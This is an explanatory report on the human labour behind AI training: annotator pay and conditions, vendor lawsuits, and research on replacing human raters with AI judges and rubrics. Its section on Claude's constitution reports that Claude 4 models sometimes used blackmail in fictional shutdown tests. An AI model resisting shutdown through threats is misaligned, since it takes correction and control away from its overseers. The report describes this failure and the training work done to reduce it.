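Her second project was to judge conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. A third project resembled the first, except that her prompts had to make the model fail. Mercor allowed no extra time for this and paid her $8 an hour less.

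On her second project, Katya judged a model's outputs, which is human feedback in the narrow sense. On the other two, she mostly produced demonstrations, rubrics and hard prompts. She did all three projects for one vendor, so the growing trade in rubrics had not replaced the older work of rating answers.

Nobody outside Mercor can easily check her story, and she could not see what the client did with her work. But her work stopped and started in a cycle that people across the industry also described to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch of work from chemists, and pauses the project to see how the batch affects the model. Test questions alone would not change a model, so these batches were probably for training. Lambert described the same routine from the buyer's side, saying the developer trains on each weekly delivery. Buyers and workers have little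 reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

### Reasoning, invented companies and private chats

Some annotators write out every step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without such examples, but at least some developers were still paying for them a year later.

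Mercor also has groups of lawyers, bankers, consultants or teachers pretend to be a team at an invented company. It gives them email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and they produce a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-center business. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model can't do, along with the answers and rubrics. A report on a model trained in such a simulated workplace might mention only "environments", although people wrote nearly everything in them.

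A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, each for a request the model could not handle. By late 2025 the models were finding the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he struggled to finish even one rubric a week. His project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke. If other fields follow this pattern, developers could keep spending more on human data while individual experts lose their jobs.

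The screenwriter Fowler described more conventional rating work in an essay reposted on askhoma.pages.dev as *I Work in Hollywood*. Fowler read users' conversations with a major chatbot, including some about whether they were lovable or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. A set of rules, known on the project as a "bible", dictated how the assistant should respond. Fowler scored each response from 1 to 5 and wrote a justification.

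Ratings like these measure how well an answer fits the client's rules, as the annotator understands them, and may hardly reflect the annotator's own taste. InstructGPT's hedging likewise probably came from OpenAI's instructions. People who want to know whose values a chatbot reflects would therefore learn more from the rulebook than from a description of the workforce.

Four platforms hired and dismissed Fowler across seven projects between February and April 2026, according to Longreads, leaving the writer little chance to become experienced at any one job. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

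Annotators can occasionally name the client, though most agreements forbid it. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a reporter who had worked for Meta and compared AI to a car with humans as its fuel. One Mercor contract allowed workers to describe their jobs only in broad phrases, such as improving models "for a top AI lab". Workers on public forums are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent new code names for projects that already have them.

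Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence keeps pay down because annotators can't prove their experience to another employer. The silence also makes their testimony less useful to outsiders. An account of grading chatbot answers for an unknown client shows that somebody buys human feedback, but it isn't evidence about any particular developer.

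There is also some doubt about how much of the work is human. Data vendors sell human expertise, so they forbid annotators to use AI. A retail expert at Mercor, whose job was to write prompts that models would fail, broke the rule after the target time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt too hard for them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The client may have recorded the prompt as an expert's work. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that screening out such material is a constant battle, but none gave a figure for how much gets through.

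### Google's raters and xAI's tutors

People who rate Google's products usually know the products are Google's, and some have spoken under their own names. Several did so in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced on September 30, 2025. The union (AWU-CWA), which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, produced it with TechEquity, an advocacy group.

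Kirn Gill II is a search quality rater for Telus, a Google vendor. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the results by how well they meet the user's needs. The task closely resembles preference labelling, but Google uses it to improve a search engine, so it is not evidence about how the company trains its Gemini models.

One worker at GlobalLogic, another vendor, rated a language model's answers for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance until her tasks changed without warning. A colleague in Texas had to reach 97 percent accuracy with guidance that did not cover the range of answers in the queue. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, so two raters doing the same job for Google may have different employers and benefits.

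Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Andrew Lauzon, a union member and "super rater" at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something and move on. A rating produced this way evaluates a Google model partly on the basis of Gemini's answers instead of the paid rater's own knowledge.

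This testimony is stronger evidence than Katya's because it names the developer and comes from people at several firms, some of whom Google could identify and contradict. It leaves little doubt that Google pays people to judge its language models' answers, but it doesn't show which judgments Google used to train Gemini and which it used only for testing.

xAI employs many of its annotators directly and calls them AI tutors. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that the company had laid off at least 500 of them, about a third of its data annotation team, and planned to hire more specialists in place of generalists. Three months later xAI got no points for data acquisition in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its silence there evidently did not mean that it had no annotators, since about a thousand people remained on the team after the layoffs.

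### A survey of 160 American workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also tried to measure how common the workers' complaints are. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

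The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

Hourly wages overstate what many annotators earn for their time. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid for time without tasks. An annotator who earned the median wage for the median hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would make $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. More than half had taken unpaid tests to qualify for jobs, and 26 percent were not paid for time spent in training.

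Some platforms pay only for finished work. Mindrift, for example, pays for each task completed accurately. Many of the Mindrift workers interviewed by the Pulitzer Center said they had waited weeks or months for tasks. A spokesperson replied that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that some contributors start only when new projects arrive.

Vendors had suspended 31 percent of the survey's respondents at some point, nearly always without pay. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, lost access for three months and got it back only because a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake.

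Many annotators read or watch disturbing material. Seventy percent of survey respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for it, and 62 percent said their employer offered no mental health support. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying said that opting out might mean getting no tasks. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers in advance about such topics, lets them stop at any time, and offers a support hotline. It also said that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts could be accurate, because the survey covered many vendors and some may treat workers better than others.

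These percentages may not hold for American annotators in general. Even a random sample of 160 could be off by about 8 percentage points either way, and this one was made up of volunteers. People with grievances were probably more willing to fill in a union's survey, but confidentiality agreements may have kept others with equal grievances from responding. The sample also included search raters and technical writers, whose work may be unrelated to training language models.

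AWU-CWA and TechEquity also appear to overstate one of their headline figures. They report that 87 percent of respondents regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, but this appears to include everyone except the 13 percent who said it never happened. Forty-six percent said it happened several times a week or more, which is still a serious problem for anyone relying on their ratings.

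The survey's findings on time limits are its most useful for judging the data itself. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker might get five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video, with no pay for going over. An Outlier worker had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving, and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Such rules reward haste, and Outlier's might also tempt a worker to exaggerate a minor fault.

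### From under $2 to $1,000 an hour

Pay for human data ranges from less than the American minimum wage to what a senior lawyer might charge. Three market summaries give figures for the top end. Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path* and *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* report rates from Bloomberg articles published in July and November 2025, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives figures for highly qualified annotators in October 2026.

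| Date | Who did the work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Kenyan workers labelling toxic text for OpenAI | Less than $2 | TIME |
| 2023 | Google search raters in the United States | As little as $10, then $14 after a raise | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| April to July 2025 | American data workers | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| July 2025 | Graduates in specialized fields | $30 to $160 | Slashdot |
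| November 2025 | Mercor workers tagging Instagram videos | $16, down from $21 | The Verge |
| November 2025 | Mercor contractors, from medical secretaries to movie directors | $20 to $185 (advertised) | Slashdot |
| November 2025 | Startup chief executives and venture capital partners, for Surge AI | Up to $1,000 (offered) | Slashdot |
| October 2026 | Coders, lawyers, bankers and other specialists | $150 and beyond, at the top | Bianet |

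The table includes both wages people earned and rates vendors offered. A venture capitalist offered $1,000 an hour may get only a few hours of work. Rates can also vary widely within one vendor. Mercor was advertising jobs at up to $185 an hour in the same month that it ended a project for Meta employing about 5,000 people at $21 an hour. It then invited those workers to a new project with the same tasks for $16 an hour.

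A graphic designer called Lindsay was one of those 5,000. She had lost 85 percent of her usual work, which she blamed on generative AI, and took a job collecting videos from Instagram Reels and tagging their contents. She named Meta as the client, but her work may not have contributed to a language model, since Meta could have used the tags for a video model or to recommend clips.

In 2025 thousands of people were still doing simple tagging and rating for little more than the minimum wage, although developers also pay large sums for lawyers and physicians. Press coverage of the $1,000 offers can easily give the impression that experts have taken over from general labellers.

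### Kenyan workers and the end of Sama

In the best-known case of low pay, TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labeled toxic text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour through Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. One worker told TIME that reading a graphic description of sexual abuse "was torture." OpenAI used the workers' labels to train a model that detects such content, as part of a safety system for ChatGPT. The case is one of the few in which journalists traced annotators' work through a vendor to a specific product.

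These workers labelled harmful text so that a classifier for a commercial chatbot could recognize it. If people rather than a model wrote that text, the labels were human data but not human feedback, because nobody was judging a model's answers. The workers had to read the same text either way. Someone who looked only for preference labels in the history of ChatGPT would miss them.

Sama's larger legal troubles came from a different job, moderating Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama had fired in 2019 after he organized a strike, sued the company and Meta in May 2022 over moderators' working conditions. Sama had earlier denied wrongdoing. According to the news site HapaKenya (2026), by April 2026 the Kenyan cases included allegations of human trafficking and unfair dismissal, and the workers were seeking over $1.6 billion. Moderators decide what stays on a social network, so their lawsuits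 are weak evidence about how Meta trains its language models.

That spring Meta ended its contract with Sama. Workers had reported seeing people undressed or having sex in footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, and on March 31 Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed that it was investigating possible privacy violations. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. It also said that "humans review AI content to improve product performance", with users' consent. This confirms that Meta has people check material from an AI product, but "improve" could refer to training, testing or fixing software.

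Sama attributed the change to its client's evolving needs. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that the company planned to continue data annotation and model evaluation. Seven months later, Sama decided to liquidate and blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors, as Perrigo (2026) reported on November 9 in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

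The lawsuits may be only part of the reason Sama closed, since it had also lost one of its biggest customers. The closure makes Meta's part in the cases more important for the workers. If they win, Sama may be unable to pay them because it has sold its assets, whereas Meta could.

### Two leaked documents from Surge

Vendors closely guard their instructions to annotators, which are much more informative than the annotators' job titles. In July 2025 journalists obtained two documents that Surge AI had prepared for its workers. One was a set of safety guidelines on how a chatbot should handle sensitive requests. The other listed websites that annotators could and could not use in work on Anthropic's models. Business Insider reported that the permitted sites included Bloomberg and the banned sites included The New York Times and Reddit.

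Anthropic replied that the vendor had made the list without its knowledge. It did not deny that Surge's annotators were working on its models, and its system card for Claude 4 had already mentioned paid contractors. Together, the list and the card are good evidence that Surge's annotators contributed to Claude. A list of approved sources shows what annotators were doing and for whom, which a payment does not.

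Leaked papers also have weaknesses, since they may be drafts or out of date, and someone chose to pass them on. The list does not show which version of Claude the work was for, how many people followed it, or whether Anthropic kept the results.

If Anthropic's reply is accurate, the leak showed that a vendor had decided which publications annotators could rely on, and that Anthropic, whose model would learn from their answers, didn't know. Such rules can affect a model, because annotators who may check a claim against one newspaper but not another will tend to approve answers that agree with the first. Better disclosure by developers would not solve this problem, since Anthropic could have published everything it knew about its human data and still have left out the vendor's rules.

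Surge's treatment of its workers is equally hard to see from outside. On its platform, Data Annotation Tech, people who lose their jobs often get no message and just find an empty dashboard. A Texan with a divinity degree had been teaching voice models to respond with the right feeling when a user's dog had died. One morning his tasks were gone and the support button no longer worked. Anthropic hasn't published its wellness standards for crowd workers, so outsiders can't tell whether dismissing people this way would break them.

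### Mercor's breach and the question of who is an employee

Mercor lost its business with Meta in March 2026 because of a security breach that worried both customers and contractors. To get work there, people give the company a video interview, proof of identity and permission to monitor their computers, and clients give it descriptions of what their models do badly.

Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before The Verge published its article in 2026, and others had brought similar cases against Surge and Scale. The suits accuse the companies of wrongly classifying employees as independent contractors, who, unlike employees, are generally not entitled to a minimum wage or overtime pay in the United States. This classification allowed Mercor to offer $16 an hour in states where the minimum wage was higher. A supervisor told workers that Mercor would not recruit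 for the project in those states but that people already on it could continue.

The main dispute is over control, because a genuine contractor decides when and how to work. The plaintiffs claim that Mercor exerts "extraordinary control" over its workers, and several people described similar control to Dzieza. Software recorded what they did on their computers, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. A former reality television producer called Chris was so afraid of exceeding his time limits that he turned the software off and finished tasks for free. In a complaint from December 2025, a man alleges that he accepted a Mercor project without knowing that he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he quit.

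Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is project-based contract work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time". Hagberg attributed many complaints to people who had expected a full-time job. The company has a point, since annotators can turn down projects, although this does not give them control over how to do the ones they accept. Some also value the flexibility. In the union's survey, 34 percent of respondents had a disability, and several people said in interviews that they could not have managed an ordinary job.

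Moneywise says the classification cases are open, and Scale was settling the one against it when Dzieza's article appeared. The claims about Mercor remain allegations until a court rules, however well they match what workers told reporters. A settlement would not decide whether the workers were employees.

It could also keep useful evidence out of public view. Annotators know what work they did but seldom know who ordered it, while lawyers in a lawsuit can demand the contracts and question managers under oath. If Mercor's cases went to trial, its clients' names and instructions could enter the public court record unless a judge sealed them.

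## Experiments that replace human judges with AI judges

Developers pay for a great deal of human judgment that they may no longer need. If a model can compare answers as well as an annotator can, a developer that never mentions annotators may be training without them. Researchers have been testing since 2022 whether models can replace annotators in this way. In the cleanest experiments, they train the same model twice, once on people's choices between answers and once on another model's choices, and then have people compare the two versions' answers.

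### Constitutional AI

One reason Anthropic looked for a substitute for human judges was that its crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which taught its assistant to avoid controversial subjects. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels about harm with judgments from a model guided by 16 written principles.

Their method has two stages. The first starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with ordinary RLHF to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then prompt the model to criticize its answer under one of the principles, picked at random, and to rewrite it. They do this four times for each request, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

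In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label for training the reward model. If answer A gets a probability of 0.8, the reward model learns to predict 0.8 for that pair instead of 1. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

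Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still made about 43 percent of the judgments. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests.

Crowd workers then compared the finished models, making 8,135 choices about harm and 10,274 about helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison favoured the new method, because Anthropic told these workers to prefer an answer that explained its refusal over an evasive one, and had not told the workers who supplied the older labels to do so. New human labels might have done just as well, but Anthropic would have had to pay for them, whereas it could change a written principle in minutes.

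When training on AI feedback went on too long, the model became preachy and told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's post about the first Claude model's principles, mentions another advantage of AI feedback, that fewer people have to read disturbing text. Kenyan workers had labelled such text for OpenAI.

### Human and AI labels for the same answers

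Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran a fairer test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using three existing collections of human comparisons. One had 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, and the other two, for helpful and harmless dialogue, had over 40,000 pairs each. For each collection, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 Large gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train the smallest PaLM 2 model.

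PaLM 2 Large judged every pair of responses twice, once in each order. It picked the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56 percent.

People judged the finished models on about 2,000 prompts, with three raters for each. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
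|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two reinforcement-trained models directly, they chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50 percent of the time and its helpful dialogue 52 percent. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which raised their ratings. After a correction for length, they beat the baseline 61 and 59 percent of the time, so their results were still close to each other.

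Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. Labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human annotators. They based the estimate on 2023 list prices for GPT-4 and for Google's annotation service, and left out the cost of training annotators.

This is good evidence that AI labels can replace ordinary annotators' choices on short summaries and simple chats, but it is weaker evidence about expert work. Lee and colleagues recommended that trained human experts remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

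### Sending only some items to people

A developer can also combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. Later experiments had more success by carefully choosing which items people should judge.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected 10,000 comparisons with labels from both people and a model. They trained a predictor to estimate how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two, then used it to decide which comparisons to send to people. The selected mixtures produced better reward models than either kind of label alone, and the method also worked on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with a moderate safety concern or a moderately complex purpose. Perhaps the model could already judge the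 simple prompts well, and the hardest were too difficult for the annotators as well.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a different way to pick the items. A model labels everything, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to find labels that are probably wrong, and people correct only those. The developer repeats the process until the data is about as good as a fully human-labelled set, with less than half the human effort.

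*ACT as Human* (2025) gives a rule for how much human checking to use when a model labels data and criticizes its own labels. Ideally, people would check only the model's mistakes, which make up 20 percent of the items if the model is right 80 percent of the time. But the model overlooks some of its mistakes, which lowers quality. Having people check a further 10 percent nearly eliminated this loss on four of six datasets and greatly reduced it on the other two.

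*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labelling preferences. The figures are rates of agreement with a set of labels that people had verified.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| A model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with relevant examples retrieved for the model | 93% | 84% |

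The model alone scored 6 points lower than people on objective tasks and 13 points lower on subjective ones. With human guidance, it did better than unaided people on objective tasks, where an AI tool can look up facts. People made the reference labels, so the test favours any process similar to the one they used.

Human labels can correct AI labels as well as replace them. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70 percent of pairs, while people would pick it in only 55 percent. A developer could discover this difference by having people label a thousand pairs, then adjust for it in a hundred thousand that only the AI has judged. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops methods of this kind, which outperformed simply pooling the human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues pooled theirs without this correction, which may be why they saw no benefit.

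Difficult comparisons could also go to a stronger model instead of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found that strong models that reason before judging handle unfamiliar answers better than reward models trained on human preferences. The strong models cost much more to run, so it makes sense to use them only when the reward model is uncertain. This finding is an argument against buying more human labels, but the experiment compared the strong judge with a reward model, not with the people whose choices had trained it.

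### Who writes the rubric

Lambert sees rubric rewards as a later use of the AI judges that developers first built to replace preference labels. Since the judge does the grading, people only need to write the criteria.

The simplest rubric reward is a weighted sum, the form given in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). If the weights add up to 1 and each criterion scores 1 or 0, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the reward for three criteria is:

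reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + w₃ × s₃

Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. A physician writes three criteria and weights them:

- The answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (0.5).
- It tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist about other painkillers (0.3).
- It uses plain language (0.2).

Answer A warns about bleeding in plain language but doesn't send the patient to anyone. Its reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. Answer B tells the patient in plain language to ask a pharmacist but never mentions bleeding, so its reward is 0.5. Training makes answers like A more likely.

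If a model had drafted the same criteria with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, answer A would get 0.5 and answer B 0.8, and training would favor B instead of A. The AI judge gives the same marks in both cases, so whoever sets the weights determines which answer scores higher.

In *Autorubric* (2026), AI grading cost about $12. Researchers took 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each and trained a small Qwen model on four fifths of them, using a Google model as the grader. Curating the criteria, about 3,000 in all, must have cost far more than the grading. On the 81 prompts held back for testing, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers picked the best of ten versions of the model using those same 81 prompts.

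The data vendor Handshake has tried to automate the writing of rubrics too. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model write several rubrics for each task and keep the one that best separated good answers from bad. The model then added criteria it had missed and removed shallow ones. On five benchmarks, scores from these rubrics aligned 9 percent better with scores from expert-written rubrics than the best rival method's scores did. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the rubrics also did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench, a test of health advice, than one trained with a rival method's rubrics.

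Models generated both rubrics, so the training result doesn't show whether physicians' rubrics would have produced a better adviser. Handshake sells human expertise, so it has little reason to exaggerate how well models can replace it, though cheaper rubrics could raise its profits.

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports less encouraging results for automatic rubrics. Rubrics that models wrote without examples captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed their detailed, clinically grounded criteria. Part of this evidence is weak because it relies on shared wording, and two rubrics can state the same requirement in different words.

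A developer can also learn criteria from writing that experts produced for other reasons. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training a model to write rubrics that separate expert text from the current model's text as sharply as possible. The paper applies this method to academic papers, Wikipedia sections and continuations of prize-winning fiction, and reports large gains over the starting model. The standard comes from human writers, but nobody had to hire them as annotators. The learned rubrics may favour the model that helped produce them, and they don't fully capture what makes the experts' writing better.

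### How often AI judges agree with experts

High agreement with experts can be misleading. Low agreement can be too, because experts disagree with one another. Suppose each expert independently gives the majority's answer 70 percent of the time. Two experts will then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A perfect judge, one that always gave the majority's answer, would agree with any single expert only 70 percent of the time.

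*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports very similar figures. Experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with one another 58 percent of the time, while an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time. By this calculation, the judge was almost as good as it could be. But the experiment had only ten pairs, so the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent.

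The same reasoning makes one of Google's results look less impressive. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labels on summaries 78 percent of the time, and noted that people agree with each other 73 to 77 percent of the time. If people agree with each other 75 percent of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them about 85 percent of the time. The researchers had also kept only pairs on which the annotator was confident, which made the human labels easier to match.

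Most research on AI judges in specialized fields concerns medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66 and 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83. Agreement was 89 percent for checking facts in accounts of hospital stays (13,290 statements) and 73 percent for rating mental health counselling. The result can also depend on how agreement with experts is counted. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent.

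AI judges agree less with physicians as the task gets harder, according to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026). Agreement ranges from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts from records, from 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and from 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians agree with each other only slightly more on diagnosis and safety, at 0.57 to 0.73, so replacing one physician with a model might not make the labels much less consistent.

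AI judges may also all err in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a medical answer handles uncertainty properly. On 50 items, the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52 percent of the answers. Four leading AI judges approved between 14 and 32 percentage points more. The sample was small, and the gap was smaller against the more lenient clinician. Using more AI judges did not help, because they tended to be lenient about the same things.

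Leniency is especially harmful in training. If a judge gives full marks to an overconfident diagnosis, reinforcement learning won't correct the overconfidence and may make it more common. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised rubric on 200 training tasks. The models' rubrics gave broadly the same pattern of scores but were generally more lenient.

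In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts agreed with AI judges' grades on 100 writing tasks 90.3 percent of the time. This was too easy a test of agreement, because the experts first read each judge's scores and reasons, and people are more likely to accept a plausible grade than to arrive at the same grade themselves.

*AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for medical second opinions, cites a study in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at spotting dangerous treatment. A developer that followed this advice would still need physicians for the checks, even if a model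 did all the grading in training.

### How Anthropic uses Claude's constitution

Anthropic has greatly expanded its use of written principles since 2022. *Claude's new constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, introduced a long document that explains Anthropic's reasons as well as its rules. Claude uses this constitution to write training material, including documents about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, and answers in line with its values. Claude also ranks possible answers, and these rankings serve as preference labels. Anthropic can use all of this material to train later models.

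People wrote most of the constitution, but they were not annotators. In *Claude's Constitution*, which has the same title as the older post, Askell and Carlsmith credit Anthropic staff, outside commenters including a bishop and several AI researchers, and earlier Claude models, which supplied some first drafts. A few dozen people therefore had a say in the standard Claude uses to rank answers, possibly without any input from the crowd workers who label preferences.

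*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that this affects commercial models. Claude 4 models had sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests where they faced a shutdown. Anthropic mostly blamed a gap in the models' safety training, the bulk of which was "standard chat-based RLHF data" with no examples of a model using software tools.

One remedy was a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude invented the dilemmas, drafted the answers and rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. An experimental model trained on these conversations misbehaved in about 1 percent of tests. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent. Anthropic has applied the techniques in this research to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so AI-written supervision has had a role in commercial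 products.

Anthropic says much less about human labels. The January announcement doesn't mention them. Kutasov and colleagues refer to "the preference model (PM) we use for RLHF" without saying who labelled its data, and the preference model in *Constitutional AI* was trained on preferences from both people and AI. Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" without saying whose preferences they were. But the system card for the same model says that Anthropic pays crowd workers for preference selection. Claude's training probably still uses some human preferences alongside Claude's own rankings, but the company hasn't disclosed the proportion.

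### Whether developers still need annotators

There is a strong case that annotators are becoming unnecessary for routine comparisons. In a 2023 Google test, AI labels matched human labels at a tenth of the cost, and AI judges have improved since. R1-Zero learned mathematics and coding without a judge. Models can now write usable rubrics, and Claude helped to draft the principles by which it ranks answers. Each time people have moved to more abstract work, models have begun to do part of it too.

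The usual reply is that people still set the standards, since they write the principles and expert rubrics and produce the labels used to check AI judges for bias. *Rubrics as Rewards* recommends that rubrics draw on human experts or good substitutes for them. Tkachenko and colleagues compared their automatic rubrics with expert-written ones. The leniency of the medical AI judges was discovered only because clinicians had graded the same answers.

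This reply is right that people are still needed, but it doesn't show that developers need many annotators. A developer's own employees can write a constitution. Fifty items were enough to raise serious doubts about four medical judges, so a developer might need a few hundred careful expert judgments instead of the million quick ones it once bought. It would need new judgments whenever its models took on new kinds of work, which may help explain why developers are spending more on experts.

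The evidence for replacing annotators with AI judges is stronger for everyday writing and conversation than for diagnosis or safety. Even for everyday tasks, people's tastes change, and a company that stopped asking people for their judgments would have no way to notice.

### Why a substitute may go unused

Anthropic and Google both kept using human judges after these experiments. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in 2022 and was still paying for preference selection in July 2026. Google's researchers reported their tie in 2023, and the company's contractors were still rating language models' answers two years later.

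Companies may have good reasons to keep using human labels. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to write short summaries, and AI feedback that matches human feedback on that task may not match it for a model that drafts contracts or runs software for hours. Human labels are also a modest expense for a company that spends billions on computing, and a biased AI judge could spoil a release used by hundreds of millions of people. A developer can use both kinds of feedback and keep the labels it has already bought.

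A company could have replaced its annotators without telling anyone. DeepSeek reported using only minimal human annotation for V4, and others may have gone further. In 2022, a fluent and helpful chatbot was good evidence that people had compared its answers, because developers had few other ways to build one. If a developer doesn't describe its training, outsiders can no longer tell from the model's quality whether annotators were involved.

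## Human feedback inherited from other models

A developer that replaces its annotators with a model may still depend on annotators, because the model has often learned from them. Human judgments can reach a new model through another model's answers or scores, or through chatbot text on the web. All three are forms of inherited use, and they can occur without the developer collecting any ratings.

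### A company with no annotators

Suppose a six-person company sells a chat assistant for gardeners. It downloads the base version of an open-weight model, which has had no post-training. It then sends 40,000 gardening questions to a large company's commercial assistant and fine-tunes the base model on the answers. When a customer asks about human feedback, the company truthfully replies that it hired no annotators.

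The large company did hire annotators, who compared pairs of answers and tended to pick the one that put the recommendation before the warnings. The commercial assistant used that order in 40 percent of its answers before training on their choices and in 80 percent afterward. About 32,000 of the saved answers therefore use the order the annotators preferred, and the gardening assistant learns to use it about as often.

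Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. When DeepSeek distilled its specialists into V4, it could use their probabilities for each possible next token. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't expose these probabilities. Outsiders therefore train on the text alone, which is enough to pass on whatever is visible in the answers, including their tone, length and structure.

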